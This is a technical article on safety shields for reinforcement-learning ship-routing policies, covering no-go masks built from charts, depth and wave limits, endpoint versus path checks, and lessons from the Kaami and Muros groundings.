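# Safety shields for learned ship-routing policies: how they enforce land avoidance and other hard constraints, and how they are checked

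## Learned routing policies and the job of a shield

Weather routing means choosing a ship's heading and speed over a voyage of hours to weeks, based on the wind, waves and currents along the way. Navigators long did this by hand, and search algorithms now do much of it. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do it. The network takes the ship's position and the weather around it and returns a heading and a speed, repeating this about every hour until the ship arrives. The learned function from situation to action is called the *policy*. Training does not guarantee that the policy will keep the ship off land or out of dangerous seas, so some designs add a *shield*, a separate component that blocks or changes any action that would break a stated rule.

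### Routing without learning

A routing service ashore recommends a route before the ship sails, follows the ship's progress, and sends a diversion when the forecast along the track turns bad. According to *Weather Routing*, a chapter of the navigation manual *American Practical Navigator*, the service bases its recommendation on forecasts, upper limits for wind and sea that depend on the ship and its loading, and curves that give the ship's speed in head, beam and following seas of different heights.

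With those curves a router can work out whether a detour saves time. A 1,500-mile passage at 12 knots takes 125 hours in calm water. If head seas cut the speed to 8 knots for 400 of those miles, it takes about 142 hours. A detour that avoids the head seas but adds 120 miles takes 135 hours. The gains over a whole fleet are modest. Precioso, Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *BERS*, cite an International Maritime Organization estimate of 0 to 5% in efficiency gains, and later studies that found average savings of 4 to 7% when the routing service also optimises speed and arrival time.

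Routes are usually compared with the great circle, the shortest path between two points on a globe. It is calculated without regard to weather or land, so a great circle between two ports may cross a peninsula.

A* (pronounced "A star") is a search algorithm that can handle both. The planner covers the sea with a grid and gives each move between neighbouring cells a penalty based on time, fuel or exposure to waves. It leaves land cells out of the grid, so no route can contain them. A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest total of penalty so far plus an optimistic estimate of the penalty still to come. When the lowest total belongs to a route that reaches the destination, no route on the grid has a lower penalty. Precioso and colleagues point out that the best route on the grid is not necessarily the best route on the sea.

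A* also needs a forecast of the weather in each cell for the time the ship will get there. *Physics-informed offline reinforcement learning eliminates catastrophic fuel waste in maritime routing* (Bora, Chalfant and Chryssostomidis, 2026) introduces PIER, a learned and shielded routing policy for the Gulf of Mexico, and compares it in simulation with an A* planner set to avoid waves. The A* routes had a mean wave exposure of 3.7 with perfect forecasts, 8.9 with errors typical of a 48-hour forecast, and 16.7 with random forecasts, on a hull-fatigue scale built from wave height, period and angle. PIER uses only the weather at the ship, so its exposure stayed at 22.9 throughout. The paper presents this steadiness as an advantage, though A* had lower exposure at every level of error. PIER had clearer advantages in other areas. It burned less fuel, reached port more often, and took under a millisecond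 per decision, while A* took between half a second and five seconds.

### A voyage as a Markov decision process

To train a policy, researchers first describe the voyage as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It has four main parts, and PIER gives an example of each.

The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the ship's situation. PIER uses 15, including position, heading, speed, wave height and period, distance and bearing to the destination, and elapsed time. None of them describes the coastline, so the policy can infer where land is only from the ship's position.

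The *action* is what the ship does next. PIER has 21 actions, which combine seven changes of heading, from 60° port to 60° starboard, with three speeds, set at 60, 80 or 100% of a base speed of 12 knots.

The *transition* is the rule that gives the next state. Suppose the ship is heading due east and the policy picks a 15° turn to starboard at full speed. If head seas slow it by half a knot, to 11.5 knots, then an hour later the ship is 11.5 nautical miles further along a heading of 105°, in whatever the weather is there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the ship got there.

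The *reward* is the score for the step. In PIER it is

$$r_t = -\left(\Delta t + 0.3\,\frac{V_t^3\,\Delta t}{1000} + 0.5\,E_t\,d_t\right) + 0.5\,p_t + b_t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step in hours, $V_t$ the speed in knots, $E_t$ the wave exposure, $d_t$ the distance sailed and $p_t$ the progress toward the destination. The bonus $b_t$ is +50 on arrival and −20 if time runs out. An hour at 12 knots costs 1 point for time and about 0.52 for fuel; at 60% speed the fuel term drops to 0.11. The formula has no term for land. Bora and colleagues left land to the shield on purpose, because in their view safety terms in the reward distort what the policy learns.

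Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected *return*, the sum of all rewards over the voyage, usually with later rewards discounted. Other designs define the same four parts differently. For example, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for the Gulf of St. Lawrence on a hexagonal grid, with a reward that balances fuel, travel time, wind resistance and variety of routes.

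Reinforcement learning methods find such a policy from experience. In *online* reinforcement learning, the learner acts in the environment or a simulator, observes the results, and adjusts. An untrained policy that steers at random will run aground many times, so this training can't be done on real ships. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains only on a fixed collection of recorded steps. It typically fails by assigning a high value to an action missing from the records, since it can't try the action and discover the mistake. PIER uses implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the records.

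PIER's records come from simulated voyages. Bora and colleagues calibrated a simulation of the Gulf with a year of ship-tracking data, then filled the dataset with A* routes and noisy goal-directed runs from that simulation. The simulation's errors therefore carry over to the policy, and no vessel has yet sailed a route the policy recommended.

### Why a penalty is not a hard constraint

Subtracting points from a policy's score whenever the ship touches bottom does not guarantee that the policy will avoid grounding, because the fuel saved by a short cut can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the long way round a cape burns 60 tonnes of fuel, a short cut across a shoal burns 48, and a policy loses one point per tonne. With a 10-point penalty for touching bottom, the short cut loses 58 points and the long way loses 60, so the policy that runs the ship aground scores better.

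A penalty of 100 raises the short cut's total to 148, well above the longer route's 60. But a third route that passes close to the shoal, also burns 48 tonnes, and grounds the ship one time in twenty has an expected total of only 48 + 5 = 53. For the longer route to have the lower total, the penalty must exceed 240 points if the risk of grounding is 5%, and 1,200 if it is 1%. With any finite penalty, a route that saves 12 tonnes will still have the lower total if its risk of grounding is small enough. Discounting weakens the penalty further. At a factor of 0.99 per hour, a grounding 100 hours ahead counts for only 37% of its penalty, while fuel saved today counts in full.

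If the penalty is raised to a million points, the policy may avoid the shoal in every situation that training covered. But off this cape the ship meets a strong onshore current that never occurred in training. The network still estimates a value for each action by extrapolating from other states. If the estimates are 55 for the short cut and 60 for the long way, the ship takes the short cut because its estimate is lower, and that estimate does not include the million-point penalty. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) make the same general point in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noting that even a correctly specified reward does not guarantee a safe policy and that learned policies are known to perform poorly in states unlike those of their training.

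Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) raise another problem in *Position*. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, but never the limit itself. In one of their examples, no coefficient works. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the task to minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and the violation is largest. For any $c$ above 1, it is at 0, where the constraint holds with room to spare but the objective is at its worst. When $c$ is exactly 1, the two endpoints tie. A ship under such a trade-off would either ignore the shoal or stay much farther from it than necessary.

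Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that keep the limit explicit and adjust the weight on it during training. They concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may still be violated on new data, so even a better-trained policy needs a check at sea.

Ordinary route planners also use penalties. The algorithm of Precioso and colleagues penalises land crossings and treats its weather limits, 20 m/s of wind and 7 m of wave height, as soft. But a planner produces the whole route before departure, so a navigator can lay it over a chart and reject it. Because a learned policy chooses its route hour by hour, the check has to run during the voyage.

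### What a shield does

A shield takes in the ship's current state, the policy's proposed action, and a model of which water is forbidden and where the ship could be after the action. It checks whether the proposed action respects every constraint, then outputs the action that the ship will carry out. If the proposed action passes, the shield outputs it unchanged.

Krasowski and colleagues write the decision as a function $\varphi(s, a)$, equal to 1 if the check has verified action $a$ in state $s$ as safe, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a harmless action, but it must never pass a harmful one. It therefore overestimates the range of places the ship could reach, and tests whether each place is permitted and whether a safe action remains from there (the idea behind the *safe set*). All of this depends on the model being correct. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article,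 warns that a shield will not protect against reaching a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless. For a ship, this could happen if a rock is missing from the chart.

Shields intervene in three ways. Suppose the policy proposes a heading of 080°, which leads toward land, and every heading from 095° to 140° is safe.

*Action replacement* discards the proposed action and substitutes a safe one, which need not resemble it. The substitute can be chosen at random from the safe actions or come from a dependable backup controller. Here it might be 120°, straight out to sea. PIER's shield uses this method, choosing the safe action that makes the most progress toward the destination.

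*Action projection* replaces the proposed action with the nearest safe one, here 095°. Formally, the shield minimises the distance between the new action and the old one, subject to $\varphi = 1$. This changes the policy's choice as little as possible, but corrected actions cluster at the edge of what is safe. Projection also needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which a small set of discrete actions may lack.

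*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy would have picked 080° with probability 0.5, 095° with 0.3 and 110° with 0.2, and 080° is unsafe, the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The drawback is that the shield must check many actions at each step instead of one.

Shielding came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learners. The designer states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "this never happens", and supplies a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then computes the shield in advance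 by solving a game in which the system must avoid violations and the environment is treated as an opponent trying to force one. The solution has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues also required the shield to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger the system. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it lists the safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. Shields were first applied to computer games, and later to robotics and driving. The term is now used more loosely, and PIER's shield is not computed by solving a game.

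### Three layers of decision

A shield protects only the decisions it checks, and running a ship involves decisions on at least three time scales. The voyage route sets heading and speed for the next hour or so, during which a ship at 12 knots covers about 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). Guidance works between waypoints on a scale of minutes, turning the route into a track the ship can follow and dealing with other traffic under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions. Control adjusts the rudder and engine every second or so, during which the ship covers about six metres. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses a similar hierarchy and finds that researchers often review its levels in isolation, which leaves the interfaces between them unclear.

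Those interfaces matter for safety because a shield at one level may not protect against hazards at another. A voyage shield may approve an hour at 095° because that line clears the coast by three miles. The approval does not cover a fishing boat that crosses the line twenty minutes later. Nor does it establish that a loaded tanker can make the turn, since inertia and delayed steering can prevent a ship from following an obstacle-free path. A filter on the rudder can keep the ship clear of every breakwater and still let it follow its track into a storm two days away, because the storm is outside what the filter computes. And if current or poor steering carries the ship three miles inshore of the approved line, the ship is in water that the voyage shield never checked.

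## How land, depth and weather limits become a map the shield can read

PIER's shield looks up forbidden water in a *no-go mask*, a grid over the sea in which every cell is either open or forbidden. A lookup takes almost no time, so the shield can run one at every step. Building the mask is harder, because someone has to use a coastline, thousands of depth measurements and a list of hazards to decide which cells are open. The shield has no other information about where the land is.

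Bora and colleagues say that PIER's mask comes from bathymetric data (measurements of seabed depth), but they give no minimum depth, tide or safety margin. Navigators also have to work out where a ship can safely go when they plan a route on a chart, and most of their method can be used to build a mask.

### Choosing a minimum depth

Navigators use the *electronic navigational chart*, the official digital chart that governments issue. It contains the coastline, depth contours (lines of equal depth), soundings (single measured depths) and hazards such as rocks and wrecks. A computer on the bridge called an ECDIS (electronic chart display and information system) displays it. The navigator enters a minimum depth, which a mask also needs, and the ECDIS highlights the matching contour as the *safety contour*, which separates water the ship may enter from water it should stay out of.

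The calculation starts with the ship's draught, which is how far the hull reaches below the waterline. A ship moving through shallow water also sinks a little lower, an effect called squat. The operator then adds an under-keel clearance, the water that should remain beneath the hull. Tide works the other way. Charts give depths for a very low tide, so at most hours there is more water than the chart shows. For a tanker with a draught of 10.0 m, 0.8 m of squat, 2.0 m of clearance and at least 0.5 m of tide throughout the passage, the minimum charted depth is

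$$d_{\min} = 10.0 + 0.8 + 2.0 - 0.5 = 12.3\ \text{m}$$

Subtracting the tide from the required depth is safe only if whoever makes the mask knows when the ship will be at each location. A single mask for a voyage of several days should leave the tide out, which raises the minimum depth to 12.8 m.

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) lists draught, squat, tide and any margin the company requires as parts of this sum in its *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel* (2021), which covers the loss of the ship Kaami. It adds that neither the International Maritime Organization (IMO) nor the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) gives clear guidance on a standard calculation, so each ship's managers have to decide how to do it.

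Under IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), the system must use the next deeper contour if the chart has none at the chosen depth, and 30 m if the navigator chooses no depth. On a chart with contours at 10, 15 and 20 m, the tanker's 12.8 m becomes 15 m, so water between 12.8 and 15 m deep is treated as closed although the ship could use it.

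Rounding down to the 10 m contour would be far worse, but rounding up still matters to crews because it rules out water that is deep enough. Riviera's *S-100 will revolutionise navigation* describes mariners working around safety contours that are too conservative. According to the article, S-100, a new family of chart data standards that includes depths on a fine grid, should ease this problem. The Maritime Executive's *Future proofing the maritime industry with S-100 for ECDIS* adds that live tide data will let the chart display system adjust the contour as the water rises and falls. With gridded depths, whoever builds the mask can apply the 12.8 m limit directly instead of relying on contours.

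Rocks and wrecks need separate treatment because many lie in water that is otherwise deep enough. IHO's *S-52 updated for IMO S-100 ECDIS Performance Standard MSC.530(106)*, a working draft on chart display, treats a rock or wreck as a hazard if it is no deeper than the safety contour value. Charts store many of these as points with no width, so an ECDIS reports such a hazard only if the point itself falls inside the strip of water being checked, however large the real rock is. Whoever builds the mask can avoid this by drawing a circle around each point before marking any cells.

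### Marking the cells

Once the forbidden water is on the chart, the mask maker lays a grid over it and decides how to treat cells that contain both safe and forbidden water. One option is to forbid a cell if any part of it is forbidden, and another is to check only its centre. The choice matters a great deal on a coarse grid.

Each cell in PIER's grid spans 0.1° of latitude and 0.1° of longitude. A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles, so a cell measures 6.0 nautical miles from north to south. Lines of longitude converge toward the poles, so a cell's width shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. At 30°N, a cell is 6.0 × cos 30°, or about 5.2 nautical miles, wide and covers about 107 square kilometres, slightly more than the city of Paris.

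The any-part rule guarantees that an open cell contains no charted danger, but it closes real channels. A straight north–south channel less than 5.2 miles wide cannot contain a whole cell, so the mask always closes it. Whether an 8-mile-wide channel stays open depends on where the grid lines fall, and a randomly placed grid closes it 46% of the time. A channel must be at least 10.4 miles wide to be certain of keeping one open column. Almost every harbour entrance is narrower than that, so under this rule a voyage has to start and end offshore.

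The centre rule keeps more channels open, but it can also mark land as open water. The centres of four neighbouring cells form a rectangle of 5.2 by 6.0 miles, with a diagonal of 7.9 miles. A round island just under 7.9 miles across can fit between them without touching any, and so be missing from the mask. A barrier island half a mile wide, of any length, is also missing if it runs between two rows of centres. A shield using that mask would allow a course across either island.

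The any-part rule is the right default for a hard constraint because its mistakes cause detours, while the centre rule's can wreck ships. If it closes too much, it is better to use a finer grid than to switch rules. PIER's grid spans 8.5° of latitude and 18.5° of longitude and has about 15,700 cells. Halving the cell size to 0.05° would give about 63,000, still a very small table for a computer.

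The last step is to widen the forbidden area by a margin that covers errors in the chart, errors in the ship's position and drift during a step. If the mask maker marks the cells before adding the margin, the smallest possible margin is one whole cell, which is five or six miles. A strip of water three cells wide then shrinks to one cell, and a strip two cells wide disappears. If the mask maker adds the margin to the chart before applying the grid, the margin can be one mile or a quarter of a mile, which leaves far more water open to the ship.

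### Why one coastal route had so little room

One of PIER's seven test routes runs from Port Arthur, Texas, to Mobile, Alabama. Bora and colleagues report that their grid had only two or three navigable cells across this corridor, and they attribute the route's low arrival rate of 13% to the grid. For example, a strip of water 20 miles wide from north to south is 3.3 cells wide. The any-part rule closes the cells that straddle its edges, which leaves two or three whole cells, depending on where the grid lines fall.

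A strip only two cells wide leaves a policy little room to steer. If PIER's ship is sailing at full speed along the middle of a strip 12 miles wide, a 30° turn carries it 6 miles sideways in a one-hour step, which puts it at the edge. A 60° turn carries it 10.4 miles sideways, or 4.4 miles outside the strip. The shield therefore has to block most of the turns that would take the ship around bad weather.

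Bora and colleagues expect a 0.05° grid to bring arrival rates on coastal routes close to those in open water. At that resolution, the same 20-mile strip would contain five or six whole cells. But resolution may not be the only problem. Both ports lie near 30°N, and the Mississippi delta between them reaches south to about 29°N, so the ship has to sail well off the direct bearing to Mobile whatever the cell size.

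Vaidheeswaran and colleagues use 8,687 hexagons in MariNav, their Gulf of St. Lawrence environment. Each covers about 36 square kilometres, or a third of the area of a PIER cell. The main advantage of hexagons is that all six neighbours lie at about the same distance, whereas on a square grid a diagonal move is longer than a straight one.

| | PIER cell at 30°N | MariNav hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 107 km² | 36 km² |
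| Distance to neighbouring centres | 5.2, 6.0 or 7.9 nautical miles | about 3.5 nautical miles |
| Widest round island that can miss every centre | 7.9 nautical miles | 4.0 nautical miles |

Most of the gain in the last row comes from the smaller area, not the shape. MariNav's land mask also lacks depth data, which no choice of cell would fix. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues removed land by clipping the grid to a public coastline file, so a shoal two metres under the surface counts as open water.

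### Limits that change with time, heading or the law

Land is forbidden at all times and on every heading, but other limits can change with time or heading. A grid of open and forbidden cells can't represent those changes. A more general mask is a function $M(c, \theta, t)$ that equals 1 if the ship may enter cell $c$ on heading $\theta$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise.

Some limits, such as ice or a naval exercise that closes an area for three days, depend on both the cell and the time. The mask therefore needs a new layer for each period. Layers for future periods come from forecasts or official notices and carry over any errors in them. Ships may soon receive this data on the bridge in a usable form. The Nautical Institute's *New charting standards routeing and gyros* reports that chart systems are to receive ice, weather and wave data from servers ashore, and raises concerns about the security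 of those connections.

Legal limits often depend on heading. A traffic separation scheme divides busy water into one-way lanes with a zone between them. Under the COLREGs, a ship in a lane must follow its direction, and a ship that has to cross should do so as nearly as possible at right angles. A cell in a lane running 040° is therefore open to ships heading 040° or 130° but closed to ships heading 220°. A mask that stores one value per cell must either close the lane to all ships or let them sail down it the wrong way.

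IMO lists the kinds of area that an ECDIS should detect along a route, including traffic separation zones, restricted areas, offshore production areas, military practice areas, fish farms and particularly sensitive sea areas. A ship may enter some of these, such as caution areas, if it takes care, so somebody has to sort the list into hard constraints and penalties before a shield can use it. Machine-readable versions of some of these limits are planned, and Marine Technology News lists S-100 layers for marine protected areas and traffic management among them.

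Waves depend on all three variables. PIER measures them with a hull-fatigue formula,

$$E = \frac{H_s}{T_p}\,\max(0, \cos\mu)^{1.5}$$

where $H_s$ is the significant wave height in metres (the average height of the highest third of the waves), $T_p$ is the period of the most energetic waves in seconds, and $\mu$ is the angle between the bow and the oncoming waves. Take waves of 4 m with a period of 8 s that arrive 30° off the bow. The exposure is 0.5 × 0.866^1.5, or about 0.40. The same waves score 0.50 from dead ahead, 0.18 from 60° off the bow, and zero from the side or from behind.

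The shield blocks actions that would raise the ship's exposure above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, the shield would block every heading within about 45° of the direction these 4 m waves come from. It would allow a turn of 50°, even though the ship would still be in the same waves.

The formula is a reasonable measure of fatigue from head seas but a weak definition of dangerous water. It gives a score of zero to waves from the side, which can roll a ship heavily, and to steep waves from behind, which can make it hard to steer. Because it divides height by period, it also gives 8 m waves with a period of 16 s the same score as 2 m waves with a period of 4 s. A shield that must keep a ship out of dangerous seas needs at least a separate limit on wave height, such as the 7 m that Precioso and colleagues use as a soft limit in their planner.

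Bora and colleagues also describe the threshold in two ways, without giving a value for either. In one passage the shield blocks entry to a region where exposure is too high, and in another it blocks a heading that would take the ship's cumulative exposure over the limit. Only the regional limit can go on a map, because cumulative exposure depends on everything the ship has already sailed through. With a cumulative limit, the shield might have to block one ship and allow another that reaches the same cell at the same time on the same heading. A ship could also reach its cumulative limit in mid-ocean, where every action adds exposure unless the waves come from the side or astern.

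PIER's stated inputs cover the weather in the ship's current cell, but a full-speed step ends about two cells away. Checking the water ahead would require either assuming the waves are the same there or taking them from a wider wave map.

### How far to trust the chart

All these steps depend on the chart being accurate. Charts combine surveys of very different ages, some made with modern sonar and others with a weighted line dropped from a boat. IHO's *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts* (2020) warns that charted obstacles can be up to 500 m out of position and that charted depths can be wrong by up to 7 m.

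Electronic charts carry a rating for this, called the zone of confidence, which runs from A1 for the best surveys to D, with U for water that nobody has assessed. Each rating from A1 to C comes with an error formula. For C, the depth error is 2 m plus 5% of the depth. At a charted depth of 15 m, the formulas give these errors:

| Rating | Depth error at 15 m | Position error | What the survey may have missed |
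|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.65 m | about 6 m | Full search of the seabed; significant features found |
| A2 | 1.3 m | 20 m | Full search of the seabed; significant features found |
| B | 1.3 m | 50 m | Uncharted hazards unlikely but possible |
| C | 2.75 m | 500 m | Unexpected shallow spots likely enough to plan for |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Large errors in depth likely enough to plan for |

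The tanker from the earlier example needs 12.8 m. Along a 15 m contour rated B, the true depth could be as little as 13.7 m, which is enough. If the contour is rated C, the depth could be as little as 12.25 m, which leaves less than the required clearance. A careful mask maker subtracts the depth error from every charted depth and widens every hazard by the position error, so the mask is stricter where the survey is poorer. IMO's 2022 standard calls for a similar option on the bridge that lets the navigator include survey accuracy in the route check.

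None of this helps with a rock that no survey found. Suppose a pinnacle rises to 4 m below the surface in water rated D, where the nearest soundings are a mile apart and all show 30 m. The mask marks the cell as open, and the shield approves a course over the rock. A wider margin makes no difference, because margins surround only known hazards. Any guarantee about the shield therefore covers only the hazards in the mask.

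A mask could forbid water rated D or U only where nearby charted depths are small, say under 50 m. This would keep most ocean routes open and reduce, but not remove, the risk of hitting an uncharted rock. Forbidding all water rated D or U would close large parts of the ocean that ships cross safely every day.

### Route checks on today's ships

Ships already carry a system that checks routes much as a shield would, though it only warns. Under the IMO standard that covers ECDIS equipment installed between 2009 and 2025, the system must give an indication if the navigator plans a route across the ship's safety contour. The IMO standard of 2022, optional since January 2026 and binding for equipment installed from 2029, extends this to routes that pass closer to the contour than a distance the navigator sets, and also calls for a check of the whole route. For these alerts, the system must use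 the most detailed chart data it holds, whatever the screen shows.

The check requires a planned route. A learned policy doesn't produce one, but a designer could run each hour's leg through the ECDIS to test the mask independently. Two groundings in UK waters suggest what else can go wrong.

The 90 m cargo ship Kaami ran onto a charted rock off the west coast of Scotland in March 2020 and was a total loss. Its draught was 5.40 m at the stern, but the safety contour on its electronic chart system (ECDIS) was set to 5.0 m, and nobody had changed it since the crew joined a month earlier. With those settings, the ECDIS treated some water as safe even though it was too shallow for the ship to float in at low tide. A shield with the same minimum depth would make the same mistake at every step.

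MAIB concluded that the master never ran the route check. When investigators ran it on the recovered equipment, it found 479 errors on the route. Fifteen were on the leg where the ship grounded, including a crossing of the safety contour. The check would therefore have flagged this route even with a badly chosen depth. After printing the plan, the master altered it to allow for the weather, and both versions passed over the rock. A learned policy alters the route far more often, so its check has to run automatically.

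The bulk carrier Muros ran onto Haisborough Sand, off Norfolk, in December 2016, even though its electronic chart system (ECDIS) had checked the route. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) describes how the second officer redrew the route at night, less than three hours before the grounding. The safety contour was set to 8.5 m for a draught of just over 6 m, and the ECDIS used the next deeper contour on the chart, 10 m, as the rules require. When the officer saved the new route, the ECDIS listed more than 3,000 warnings, including the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The officer assumed that most concerned the harbour approaches at either end and closed the window.

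The officer's visual check had already gone wrong because of the scale of the chart. Farther south, near another bank, the new track seemed to cross shallow water on a 1:700,000 chart, but zooming in to a 1:90,000 chart showed that it was more than a mile clear. That false alarm made it easier to dismiss the real one at Haisborough Sand, where the track also looked close on the coarse chart. The officer assumed a similar gap and did not zoom in. The finer chart would have shown the track running across the bank.

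No later alarm sounded either, because someone had disabled the audible alarm through software that normally only service engineers can reach, and the system's check for dangers ahead of the ship was inactive. The crew saw the silence as a benefit. A shield blocks actions instead of issuing warnings that a crew can dismiss, but the crew can still switch it off. They have a reason to if a coarse mask keeps marking water they know is safe as off-limits.

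## Checking one step ahead and replacing unsafe actions

The simplest way for a shield to use a no-go mask is to predict where the ship will be at the end of the next step and look up that position in the mask. If the ship would be on land or in seas that are too rough, the shield replaces the policy's action with another. PIER's shield makes this check once an hour.

### The PIER shield step by step

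Each of PIER's 21 actions pairs a change of heading (none, or 15°, 30° or 60° to either side) with a calm-water speed of 7.2, 9.6 or 12 knots. Bora and colleagues describe the shield in prose. The most direct reading gives this procedure:

1. The policy proposes one of the 21 actions.
2. The shield calculates where that action would put the ship an hour later, from the new heading and the speed the ship would make in the present weather.
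3. The shield looks up that position in the no-go mask. If the cell is land, the action is unsafe.
4. The shield compares the wave exposure there with a preset threshold. If the exposure is higher, the action is unsafe.
5. If the action passes both tests, the ship carries it out.
6. If it fails either test, the shield tests the other 20 actions and chooses the safe one that makes the most progress toward the destination. This is the *fallback action*.
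7. The ship holds its heading and speed for an hour, and the procedure starts again.

Suppose the ship is heading 090°, its destination bears 080°, and the policy proposes 105° at 7.2 knots. If the shield blocks that action and every other heading is safe, the fallback heading is 075°, only 5° off the destination. The ship could take that heading at any of three speeds, and the fastest makes the most progress. The ship therefore does 12 knots instead of the proposed 7.2 and burns more than four times as much fuel per hour.

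### Two descriptions of one shield

Bora and colleagues describe the shield twice, in a passage on its design and in another on running PIER aboard a ship, and the two descriptions differ on almost every point.

| | Design passage | Shipboard passage |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 21 actions | 8 headings |
| Wave limit | Exposure in the region the ship would enter | Exposure added up over the voyage |
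| Fallback action | The safe action that points best at the destination | The policy's next-best safe action |
| If every action is unsafe | Not stated | Not stated |

A cell on a square grid has eight neighbours, so the shipboard passage may describe a version in which the ship moves from cell to cell. A supplementary experiment in an invented island basin used yet another design that let the policy choose any heading and speed. Bora and colleagues plan to release their code when a journal accepts the paper, and readers should then be able to tell which shield produced the results.

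These differences matter because Bora and colleagues claim that the shield provides a hard safety guarantee and keeps the policy optimal among safe actions. Whether each claim is true depends on details that the two passages don't specify or describe differently.

### Jumping over land

At 12 knots, a one-hour step covers 12 nautical miles. Suppose a strip of land lies across the ship's course from 5 to 11 miles ahead. An *endpoint check*, which tests only the position where the step ends, finds open water at 12 miles and approves the action, even though a real ship would run aground after 25 minutes.

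The two slower speeds would end the step 7.2 and 9.6 miles ahead, both on land, so the shield would block them. The fallback rule would then replace a blocked action with the one that makes the most progress among those that pass the check. If the destination is straight ahead, that is the same heading at 12 knots, which would take the ship across land at full speed.

The endpoint check misses this strip whenever the near shore is less than 6 miles ahead at the start of the step. A ship arriving in 12-mile steps could start its last step anywhere within 12 miles of the shore, so the check fails about half the time. PIER's grid produces strips like this because its cells are 6 miles long from north to south, and a ship steaming south at full speed moves two cells per step. A finer mask makes the problem worse because it can show narrower strips of land. If it shows a barrier island at its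 true width of half a mile, the check misses the island 96% of the time.

Neither of PIER's descriptions makes clear whether the shield checks the water between the start and end of a step. In the design passage, the shield rules out actions that would move the ship "onto land", and in the shipboard passage, it rules out headings that would "enter a land cell". Either phrase could refer to the endpoint alone or to the whole step.

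Planners that move between neighbouring cells mostly avoid the problem, because there is no cell in between for the ship to jump over. *Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) allows a move between two neighbouring cells only if both are open. The one exception is that this rule permits a diagonal move that passes between two land cells touching at a corner.

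Planners with longer segments have to check for land along each segment. Precioso and colleagues sample points inside each segment of a route, because testing only the waypoints would miss some land crossings and let the optimiser avoid the land penalty by stretching one segment across an obstacle. A policy trained with a check of endpoints only could learn to do the same. Sampling can still miss land narrower than the gap between samples, so Precioso and colleagues also compared every segment of their 1,464 final ocean routes with coastline polygons.

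A shield can use a *path check* to test all the water the ship crosses during a step. It draws a line from the ship's position to the predicted endpoint, widens it by a safety margin, and blocks the action if the band touches forbidden water. With a one-mile margin on each side, a 12-mile step becomes a band two miles wide. The shield should also test wave exposure along this band, since a ship can cross a storm within an hour and end the step in calmer water.

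The margin has to cover the ship's width, errors in its position, the room it needs to turn, and drift. PIER's motion model counts only the part of the current that runs along the ship's course, so it leaves out sideways drift. A cross-current of one knot would carry the ship a nautical mile off course in an hour and use up the whole margin. If the mask already includes a margin for drift, the shield should not add another.

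Checking a path takes very little computing. On PIER's grid at 30°N, a 12-mile line passes through at most five cells, so testing all 21 actions takes at most 105 lookups. Halving the cell size raises the maximum to nine cells per line. To enforce the margin, the shield could use a table of the distance from each cell to the nearest land, as Precioso and colleagues do to keep routes away from the coast. The table needs small cells. Distances between the centres of PIER's cells can overstate the true gap by up to 7.9 miles, which is too large an error for a one-mile margin. With cells of 0.01°, the maximum error falls to 0.8 miles.

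The greater drawback is that the shield blocks some routes. With a one-mile margin, it closes every channel less than two miles wide. It also closes wider channels that bend too often, because even PIER's slowest action needs 7.2 miles of clear water in a straight line. Ten-minute steps would cut the distance covered per step at full speed to two miles, but a policy trained on one-hour steps would probably need retraining. If PIER's shield checked only the endpoint of each step, some of the simulated ships that arrived may have crossed land, and checking the whole path would lower the arrival rate.

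### When the shield blocks every action

The fallback rule assumes that at least one action is safe. With a cumulative wave limit, that assumption can fail in open water.

Suppose the limit is 100 and exposure builds up with every mile sailed, as it does in PIER's reward. This is a plausible figure, since PIER's voyages from Brownsville to Key West had a mean total of 109. The ship is heading straight into waves 2 m high with a period of 8 seconds. Each mile adds 0.25, so an hour at 12 knots adds 3, and the ship reaches the limit after about 33 hours. The action that adds least is a 60° turn at 7.2 knots, which adds

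$$\frac{2}{8} \times (\cos 60^\circ)^{1.5} \times 7.2 \approx 0.64$$

If the ship is heading straight into the waves when less than 0.64 remains, the shield has to block all 21 actions. Sailing with the waves on its side would add nothing, but that requires a 90° turn, and PIER allows only 60° per step. A ship that starts at least 30° off the waves can turn far enough, but after that it can sail only with the waves on its side or behind it, so it can't make progress toward a port in the direction the waves come from.

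A regional limit can cause the same problem. If a storm spreads over the ship and raises exposure above the threshold for 30 miles around, every action ends in forbidden water, including the one that leads out of the storm fastest.

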